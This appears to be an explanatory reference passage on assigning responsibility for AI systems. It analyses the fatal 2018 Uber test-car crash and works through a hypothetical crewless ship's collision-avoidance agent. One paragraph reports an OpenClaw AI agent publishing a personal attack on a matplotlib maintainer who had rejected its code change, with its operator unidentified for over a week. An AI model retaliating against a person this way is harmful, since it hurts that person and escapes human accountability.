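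Porter and colleagues distinguish this from a "liability sink", in which the nearest human bears the legal liability. In their example, a hospital gives doctors AI recommendations and relies on the doctors to catch the bad ones, while its culture encourages them to defer to the system. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation may then be liable for an error that began with the software. Porter and colleagues say the operator is often the easiest person to sue. That may be true in medicine, but someone with a large claim usually has good reason to sue the company, which has more money. Prosecutors have no such financial reason to pursue the company instead of the operator.

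A responsibility gap can produce a moral crumple zone. If people want a culprit and nobody fits, they may settle for the person whose mistake is easiest to see. That person may still deserve some blame. Porter and colleagues would ask whether the job demanded too much of her, whether she could realistically have acted differently, and whether she understood the situation.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

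On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber was in control, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

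The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle and as an unknown object, then classified her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It detected that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

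The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the software was meant to check the hazard or the safety driver was meant to take over, but the software gave Vasquez no signal that the pause had begun. When it ended, the rules allowed hard braking only if that would avoid the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually, with 0.2 seconds left before impact.

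Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterwards. Her phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

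Matthias's argument does not fit this case well. The changing labels may have come from learned parts of the software, whose errors are hard to predict, but people chose to discard the tracking record and to delay the braking. Uber also knew about jaywalkers. It used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to watch for them, and drivers told the investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Yet Uber's software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

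The table combines the investigators' findings with the role-by-role analysis in *What's my role?*.

| | Task or duty | Causal contribution | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Task: do all the driving on a mapped route | Failed to predict Herzberg's path and did not brake in time | None, since it is not a legal person |
| Safety driver | Task and legal duty: watch the road and take over in an emergency | Looked away for about five of the last six seconds | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
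| Uber | Good practice: assess the risks of testing and supervise its drivers. Moral duty: maintain a sound safety culture | Turned off Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second person from the car and rarely checked on drivers | No criminal charge; settled with the family; Arizona suspended its testing |
| State regulator | Oversee testing, with few specific rules | Did not require a plan for managing the risks | None |

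*What's my role?* lists no known legal duty for Uber's risk assessment, its safety culture or its decision to turn off the Volvo's braking. Perhaps no specific rule covered these, but a company that tests cars on public roads presumably owes pedestrians a duty of reasonable care. Because Uber settled, no court decided whether it had breached that duty, which *What's my role?* describes as a missed opportunity.

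The paper also suggests that Uber's poor risk analysis may not have been voluntary, because the division feared for its survival and its managers discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. This pressure might excuse an engineer who kept quiet to save her job, but it is a weak excuse for Uber, which created much of it.

### Was the software a cause?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors, but does not list the software's failure. These findings do not clear Uber or the software, because the NTSB does not assign fault and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

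Lawyers commonly ask whether harm would have happened without a particular event. This test fails when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together. Either fire would have burned the house down without the other, so the test implies that neither was a cause. Hart and his colleague Tony Honoré proposed a better test in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed it under the name NESS, for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Under NESS, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. One fire, dry timber and the absence of a fire engine are enough to burn the house down. The other two conditions would not be enough without the fire, so the fire was a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second fire. Porter and colleagues recommend this test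 for accidents involving AI.

In Tempe, the following conditions were together enough for the collision:

- Herzberg was walking into the car's path.
- The car was approaching at about 44 mph.
- The software neither braked nor steered away in time.
- Volvo's own emergency braking was off.
- Vasquez did not intervene in time.

Uber later simulated the crash with an improved version of the software. It recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, and the car did not hit her. Uber had an interest in that result, but it is supported by the fact that 350 feet is several times the distance the car needed to stop. The set is therefore not sufficient for the crash if the software works properly and everything else stays the same, which makes the software's failure a cause.

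The same test identifies Vasquez's inattention, since the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also identifies Uber's decision to turn off Volvo's braking while Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph, a speed she would have been much more likely to survive.

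The one-second delay may also have been a cause of Herzberg's death. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began and could have stopped in about 21 metres with its brakes fully on. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but far more slowly.

The simpler but-for test would have given much the same answers here, since any one of these safeguards would probably have saved her. NESS would matter more if two programs had each blocked the brakes, and either one would have been enough. Fixing only one would have left the brakes blocked, so the but-for test would count neither as a cause, while NESS would count both.

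NESS does not rank causes, and many things can qualify as causes under it. Herzberg's own decision to cross is one. Another might be the decorative brick paving on the central reservation, which looked like a footpath and was replaced with rocks by the city after the crash. Omissions are even harder to limit, because anyone in Tempe could have stood by the road and stopped her. We ignore most of these people because stopping her was not their job. We therefore need to know who had which role to decide which omissions are worth investigating.

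### One job

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, Reuters). According to NHPR, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completes probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The offence does not require actual harm, so her plea does not settle who caused Herzberg's death.

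Vasquez was partly responsible for the crash. Uber had trained her for three weeks and banned phones in its cars. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She knew her job was to monitor the driving, and she could have put the phone away.

The driver had two jobs, although the prosecutor said at her sentencing that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simpler tablet for the recording, so that it could run more cars. This also removed the person most likely to notice if the driver stopped watching the road.

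Uber had good reason to expect that some drivers would stop paying attention. People tend to do so when they supervise automation that rarely fails, which safety researchers call automation complacency. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its drivers breaking its rule on phone use and dismissed nine of them. A camera in Vasquez's car recorded her, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings before the crash. Uber gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. After the crash, it put a second person back in its cars and installed a system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

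One of the York group's criteria for a good assignment of responsibility is that the person can fulfil it. Any trained driver can watch the road for one trip, but it is much less realistic to expect every driver to do so alone, night after night, while supervising a system that seldom needs help. A single lapse can therefore be the driver's fault even though the company should have planned for lapses.

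Arizona relied on the safety driver too. From 1 March 2018, companies that tested cars with nobody inside had to submit a statement that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to reach a safe state if the driving system failed. Uber did not have to submit one, because its cars had a person in them.

Porter and colleagues call the case a liability sink while accepting that Vasquez was negligent. The description fits in that she alone was criminally liable. But her liability did not absorb Uber's, because prosecutors had cleared the company before they charged her. They could have charged both, and convicting Uber would not have made her innocent. Uber did face consequences outside the criminal courts. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor ordered it to suspend testing in the state, and Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for nine months.

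### How people divide blame

In 2020, the psychologist Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments that asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation. However, the participants read only short descriptions of the crashes, while a jury would hear days of evidence about the software.

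In 2021, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha reported two experiments, with 200 participants each, about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same decisions, and saw them as causes to a similar degree. But they were more willing to attribute forward-looking responsibilities to the humans. This is almost the reverse of the York group's position that AI systems can have tasks but can never be blamed.

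The FAA fears that describing AI in human terms will make people lose track of which humans are responsible. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) comes closest to testing this. Joo gave participants real cases of wrongdoing that involved AI, such as software that put racist labels on photographs. In some versions, Joo gave the AI human details, such as a name, an age and a hobby. People who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more. They gave the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it among the parties, but they blamed the company no less when they rated each party separately.

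The FAA's fear is therefore better founded where people have to divide blame into shares. American juries often do this in civil cases, assigning percentages of fault that add up to 100. A court can keep the AI from reducing the company's share by leaving it off the verdict form, since the AI couldn't pay anyway. Newspaper readers have no fixed amount of blame to give out, so they can blame the software without blaming the company any less.

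Joo varied how human the AI seemed but not whether it was called "responsible", so the effect of that word remains uncertain. An experimenter could test it by describing the Tempe crash to two groups, telling one that the software was responsible for detecting pedestrians and the other that Uber had to make sure the software detected them. Both groups would then say how much Uber should pay. A company that expected the first wording to save it money would have a motive to use it.

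### Is unaccountability built in?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that nobody answers for some AI systems because of how people build and deploy them. They think most research treats the problem as a set of obstacles, such as secrecy or poor record-keeping, that more effort could remove. In their view, some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible unless the arrangement changes, which they call "constitutive AI unaccountability".

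One study drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that can produce a responsibility gap, and turned each into a question. The questions include whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for harm, whether the person who is formally responsible has the power to intervene, and whether human oversight can keep up with the system.

They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions present. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. With the operator unknown, people treated the agent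 as a party to the dispute. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

The score of 17 out of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because three of the questions test whether the AI system itself can be held to account and leave open whether a person or a firm can be. They ask whether the system is a legal person, whether it is like a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The answers would also be no for a forklift, yet investigators of a forklift accident can usually find someone to question.

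Nguyen and colleagues accept that new rules or different incentives would overcome most of the conditions. But where accountability would require something that no candidate has, such as an AI system's ability to feel remorse, they say governments can only make humans liable regardless of fault or restrict where the system operates. Either remedy still allows an AI agent to have a safety role. California used the second in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways but let them keep running on other roads.

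The missing operator is the more serious problem, but it is easier to solve for a car or a ship than for an agent on somebody's laptop, because vehicles have registration numbers and are hard to hide. A state can keep a driverless car off the road until a named firm accepts liability for it. The firm would still have to give somebody the job of watching how the car behaves and the authority to stop it. The car Vasquez was sitting in was known to be Uber's and had a camera pointed at her, but Uber had not made sure that anyone looked at the recordings.

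## A worked example: assigning collision avoidance to a ship's AI agent

Nobody can take over from the AI agent of a crewless ship that has lost contact with the shore, whereas Uber's safety driver could have taken over at any moment. Porter and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imaginary collision involving such a ship. A remote operator in a centre on land is steering a cargo ship between two ports when she sees that it will hit another vessel unless it changes course or speed. The link fails before she can send a command. The ship's systems detect the failure and switch to autonomous operation.

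The ship's collision-avoidance system combines data from cameras, radar, echo sounders and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A neural network classifies any obstacles. The developers trained it to work when data from one of these sources is poor. In this example, however, it is raining heavily, and the owner has neglected the cameras, leaving more salt on the lenses than the network can handle. The network fails to classify an obstacle in time, so the system never issues a command to turn.

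The other vessel's crew expect the ship to follow the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. A radio tracking system shows them the ship's position, course and speed, but not what it is about to do. By the time they realise it will not turn, they cannot get out of the way. The collision kills several of them and spills a large amount of fuel into the sea.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. According to IMO (2026), the code covers large cargo ships that trade internationally, took effect on 1 July, and will be voluntary for at least two years. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version should come into force in January 2032.

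IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". It also makes a human master responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, although the master may be on shore. After the collision, a lawyer could therefore call both the software and the master "responsible", but could take only the master to court.

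### What the agent must do

The STPA below, including its numbers, is this reference's own extension of the ship story by Porter and colleagues, who do not carry out an STPA themselves. The IMO lists STPA among the methods companies can use to assess the risks of autonomous ships.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write each hazard as a system, a condition to prevent and the losses it could lead to. Besides the safety constraint that inverts this condition, a further one can cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For the ship, these are:

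- **Hazard:** The ship comes closer to another vessel than a set minimum distance, which could lead to deaths, damage and pollution.
- **Safety constraint:** The ship must keep at least the minimum distance from other vessels.
- **If the hazard occurs:** The ship must detect that it is too close and act to prevent a collision or reduce its force.

This list omits salt on the cameras because salt is a possible cause of the hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who confuse hazards with their causes can overlook other causes. An analyst who started from the salt might recommend lens wipers and never ask why the ship kept going when it could not identify an obstacle.

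The agent's responsibility could then read as follows. While it controls the ship, the agent must detect vessels on a collision course and change course or speed, as the COLREGs require, early enough to keep the minimum distance. If it cannot tell what an object is, it must assume that the object is a vessel. If it cannot detect vessels far enough away to avoid them, it must slow the ship down and report the problem.

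The last two sentences adapt the COLREGs' existing requirements for human sailors, who must assume there is a risk of collision if they are in doubt and must keep to a speed that suits the visibility. If the agent assumed that every unclear object was a vessel, the ship might keep swerving to avoid waves. The agent also needs to know what kind of vessel it has met, because a ship under engine power must usually give way to one that is sailing or fishing. It therefore still has to classify objects, but it must not wait indefinitely for a classification before acting.

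To carry out this responsibility, the agent needs certain beliefs (by which Leveson and Thomas mean the contents of its process model), feedback to keep those beliefs accurate, and commands it can issue based on them.

| Belief | Feedback | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the link to shore works | A regular signal from the remote operations centre | Take control; return control |
| What is nearby and where it is heading | Radar, lidar, cameras and tracking radio | Change course or speed |
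| How far away the agent can detect a vessel | Image-quality checks; comparison of cameras with radar | Slow down; alert the shore |
| Whether the ship is doing what the agent commanded | Heading, speed and rudder angle | Repeat the command; sound the horn; warn others by radio |

Porter and colleagues' story doesn't suggest that their system has the third belief, so the system may not detect how poor its view has become. IMO recommends that an autonomous system be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions its designers allowed for, and that there be an alert when a critical system is about to leave them. On a ship that has lost its link, the alert reaches nobody, so the agent has to slow down without waiting for an answer.

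### Whether 360 seconds are enough

The York group's criteria require the agent's task to be achievable, which engineers can check with simple arithmetic. Suppose the two ships are approaching each other at a combined speed of 20 knots, or 20 nautical miles an hour, and the agent can detect the other vessel at 2 nautical miles. They would meet a tenth of an hour, or 360 seconds, after detection. If the agent needs 60 seconds to identify the vessel and choose a manoeuvre, and the ship needs another 180 to get clear, avoidance takes 240 seconds, so the task is achievable with 120 seconds to spare.

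If salt halves the detection range to 1 nautical mile, only 180 seconds remain and the agent can no longer do the task. It could follow its program perfectly and still hit the other vessel. At this speed, it needs to detect vessels from at least about 1.33 nautical miles away, so it can lose at most about a third of its range.

Slowing down would make the task achievable again. With a range of 1 nautical mile, the combined speed must be no more than 15 knots. If the ship was doing 12 knots and the other vessel 8, the ship would have to slow to 7. A large ship takes a long time to lose speed, so the agent must slow down when its range falls, before another vessel appears. Rudders are also less effective at low speed, so the manufacturer would have to remeasure the time avoidance takes at 7 knots.

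The timing of the handover also matters. Suppose the cameras are clean and the remote operator sees the other vessel at 2 nautical miles, but watches it for 150 seconds before deciding to turn. If the link fails then, the agent has 210 seconds left for a task that takes 240. The manufacturer could solve this by keeping the agent running in the background while the operator steers. The agent would already have identified the vessel and would need only 180 seconds, so it could still avoid the collision if it detected the lost link within 30 seconds.

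A company that tests only how accurately the network labels pictures would miss both problems. The network might label every vessel correctly at 1 nautical mile, when it is too late for the ship to turn.

### Pairing the agent with people and firms

This example tests the rule that each responsibility given to an AI agent needs an answerable party, the person or firm that must answer for a controller's failure. That party must have the information and power to correct the failure. An insurer would not be enough, because it can pay for a collision but may be unable to clean a camera or change the software. The table applies the rule to the ship.

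| Duty | Answerable party | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the detection range and speeds the agent needs | Manufacturer | Turning trials and detection tests | Change the design or limit autonomous operation |
| Test the network with dirty lenses and disclose its limits | AI supplier | Training data, test results and reports from ships | Retrain the network |
| Test the agent on the finished ship | Manufacturer | Sea trials and simulations | Refuse to deliver the ship |
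| Maintain the cameras | Owner | Image-quality readings and inspections | Clean the cameras or delay sailing |
| Monitor the agent and warn other vessels | Remote operator | Live data while the link works, and the last known course afterwards | Take control while the link works; call other vessels through a separate channel |
| Withdraw the agent if it is not safe enough | Owner | Incident reports from all its ships | Turn off autonomous operation or keep ships in port |

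Each firm would also have to name a person or team for its duties, since "the owner" of a ship is often several layers of companies. The IMO recommends attaching to the ship's safety certificate a summary of how tasks are allocated, and that summary would be a sensible place to record the names.

The owner could clean the cameras but may not have known how far the agent could see. The operator had the information she needed but couldn't act on it after the link failed. Nobody could correct the agent during the last few minutes, so the rule fails if "correct" means stopping a mistake in progress. The rule can still hold over a longer period, because the owner could have cleaned the lenses before the voyage and the manufacturer could have added a range check years earlier.

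The same difficulty affects the IMO's code, which holds the master responsible for safe operation "at all times" and asks that the master have the means to intervene when necessary. A master on shore cannot intervene while the link is down. Friedman (2026), who analyses a draft of the code in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between defining a function as free of human intervention and requiring human oversight of it. The two are compatible as long as the human can intervene, even if they usually do not need to. They conflict while the link is down, and a master who is liable for that period could become a liability sink.

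IMO's partial answer is the fallback state, a condition the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its planned limits. In this example, the ship might slow down, sound its horn and broadcast a warning. Engineers would have to choose the fallback carefully, because a ship that stops in a busy channel becomes an obstacle. A simple device could trigger the fallback whenever the link was down and the detection range was too short, and somebody would have to be accountable for that device too.

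### Looking for bad assignments

*What's my role?* lists seven guidewords for finding problems in a set of responsibilities. The York group adapted them from earlier work on responsibility and from a hazard analysis method in which engineers ask, for example, what would happen if a plant added too much of a chemical. Applying them to the ship reveals the following problems.

| Guideword | Problem | Possible change |
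|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has to check how far the agent can see | The manufacturer adds a range check |
| Misassigned | The operator must take over if the agent fails, even without a link | A fallback device on board does it |
| Overloaded | One operator watches three ships, and all three lose their links together | The owner limits the number of ships per operator |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The link returns during a turn, and the operator and agent steer in opposite directions | The agent keeps control until the operator explicitly takes it |
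| Early, late or out of order | The agent starts identifying the vessel only after the link fails | The agent runs in the background |
| Insufficient or partial | The supplier tested the network with light salt but not heavy salt | The supplier tests it until it fails and reports the limit |
| Incorrect | The agent classifies the vessel as a buoy | The agent compares the label with the object's speed |

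Some of these problems involve the AI agent doing its own task badly, but several are faults in how people divided the work, which an accurate network would not fix. The guidewords do not guarantee a complete list, since analysts still have to think of the salt or the returning link.

The changes can also create new problems. *What's my role?* applies the guidewords to an AI tool that predicts complications in people with type II diabetes. The analysis led to extra checks, many of them for the doctor, who had to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the tool's explanation and rely on clinical expertise if the two disagreed. This could lengthen consultations and overload the doctor. On the ship, the remote operator is the easiest person to give extra checks to, so an analyst should go through the guidewords again after adding any.

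### All four senses of responsibility

The table combines the pairing above with the legal possibilities that Porter and colleagues describe, and adds Hart's capacity responsibility, which their framework omits. It assumes that the ships met at the speeds in the first calculation and that the agent took over in time for clean cameras to have made a difference.

| | Role | Causal | Liability | Capacity |
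|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Task: avoid collisions while in control | Yes: gave no command to turn | None | No sign that it understands a duty |
| Remote operator | Monitor, steer and warn | Not for the lost command; perhaps for failing to warn | Possible if she could have warned the crew | Yes |
| Owner | Maintain the cameras; withdraw the agent | Yes: left salt on the lenses | Civil and criminal liability possible | Yes, through its staff |
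| Manufacturer | Specify and test the ship | Yes: judged the system safe to install | Loses a product liability claim in the story | Yes, through its staff |
| AI supplier | Train and test the network; disclose its limits | Yes: supplied a network that could not cope | Civil liability possible | Yes, through its staff |
| Camera maker | Make cameras suited to salt water | Perhaps | Civil liability possible | Yes, through its staff |
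| Communications provider | Maintain the link | Yes, if it could have prevented the failure | Civil liability possible | Yes, through its staff |

The operator could not have sent the command after the link failed, so Porter and colleagues do not hold her morally responsible for that omission. But she might have been able to warn the other crew, and if she had a moral duty to do so, she could be partly to blame for their deaths. The owner looks more blameworthy, since it could have maintained the cameras and foreseen that neglecting them would make a collision more likely.

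Porter and colleagues assume that a product liability claim against the manufacturer succeeds, but they note that a claimant might prefer to sue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras. A lawyer can show a jury salt on a camera lens more easily than trace a neural network's mistake to a particular company. The easiest firm to sue may therefore be one that played a fairly small part.

The owner could also be criminally liable without proof of bad intent. Under British regulations from 1996, the owner and anyone "responsible" for the ship's conduct can commit an offence if the ship breaks the COLREGs, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Under the IMO's definition, software is also "responsible" for control actions, but a prosecutor could not charge it because the regulations apply to persons.

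Friedman points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as something humans do, and asks whether a spill caused directly by an autonomous ship would count. The fuel spill in this example probably would, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and people sent the ship to sea.

The causal column depends on when the link failed. If it failed so late that the agent had only 210 seconds, the owner could argue that clean cameras would not have saved anyone. This argument works under the but-for test, but NESS allows both the salt on the cameras and the late handover to be causes, like two fires that reach a house together. An investigator would need the ship's records to know which case applied. The IMO recommends that operators keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's automated decisions.

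### A model that the firm cannot inspect

The manufacturer may have bought the neural network as a finished product, without access to its weights or training data. *What's my role?* describes a similar problem with the software used to build AI systems, which can contain bugs that developers cannot look for because they have neither the source code nor proper documentation.

The manufacturer can be a suitable answerable party without inspecting every weight in the network. It can measure the distance at which the network recognises vessels, demand test results, refuse updates it has not tried, and turn the agent off. A shipowner relies on an engine without knowing exactly how its maker cast the metal. But an engine's behaviour usually changes gradually with heat or load, while a network that works in light salt alone and in heavy rain alone may fail when they occur together, and no one can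 test every combination of conditions.

Turning the agent off is also a poor remedy if the ship has no other way to avoid collisions when the link fails, because the owner would have to put a crew on board or keep the ship in port. If a contract prevents the manufacturer from testing or refusing updates, only the supplier can correct the agent, and the supplier should be answerable for doing so. If the supplier cannot correct the network either, no one is a suitable candidate under the rule, and the company should give the task to something else.

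Porter and colleagues ask when engineers have done enough to make such a system safe, given that it will never classify every obstacle correctly, but they do not answer. The pairing rule does not settle the question either, because a firm may have the information and power to keep improving a network for another ten years, and somebody still has to decide when the ship may sail.

### Several suppliers

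To keep their example manageable, Porter and colleagues assume that one manufacturer builds the whole ship and that nobody adds equipment later. Real projects can involve more parties. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes an agreement between a shipping company, a shipbuilder, a supplier of autonomous navigation and ABS, which will evaluate the design's safety. The partners plan to leave the bridge of a large ore carrier empty only in low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean. ABS's chief technology officer said the difficulty was how the systems, the ship and the conditions interact, rather than any single system.

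Suppose the camera maker tells owners to clean the lenses weekly, but the AI supplier assumes they will do it daily. The owner cleans them every Monday, and the ship hits another vessel on a Saturday. Each firm has done what its own documents required. Nobody had to compare the two documents, though the rule may appear to hold because someone is answerable for every component.

The remedy is to make one firm answerable for whether the components work together. The manufacturer is usually the best candidate because it chooses and installs them. Washington's bill on driverless cars similarly gave each computer driver exactly one manufacturer. The firm would need the right to see the suppliers' assumptions and reject their parts, or it would be answerable for a combination it could not change. An owner who later replaced the cameras would have to take over that duty or ask the manufacturer to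 test the ship again.

### An agent that delegates

Suppose the ship's agent is a language model that manages the whole voyage. It asks a weather company's agent for a visibility forecast, and that agent passes the request to a third agent, owned by a firm the shipowner has never heard of. The third agent returns yesterday's forecast. The ship's agent expects clear weather, does not slow down, and meets a fishing boat in fog.

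The owner can be answerable for letting its agent rely on others, much as a commander is answerable for seeing that the troops do their job. The owner could forbid its agent to use that forecast again, but it could not correct the third agent, which might be giving the same forecast to five hundred other ships. The firm that could correct the third agent might not know that any ship was using it. Nobody could have listed this firm when the ship was certified, because the agents chose each other during the voyage.

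A company could preserve the pairing by letting its agent delegate only to approved agents, each with a known answerable party, and by requiring those agents to follow the same restriction. It would also need to record every request and answer. This would make delegation somewhat less flexible and so less useful, but a ship does not need to find a new weather service during a voyage.

The owner would do better to forbid the agent from delegating collision avoidance at all. With clean cameras the agent has 120 seconds to spare, and if each request to another agent took 15 seconds, eight requests in a row would use them up. The owner could still have a second agent check the first one's decisions in parallel, since IMO's definition allows software to supervise control actions. The second agent would need its own party to answer for it, with access to its records and the authority to switch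 it off.
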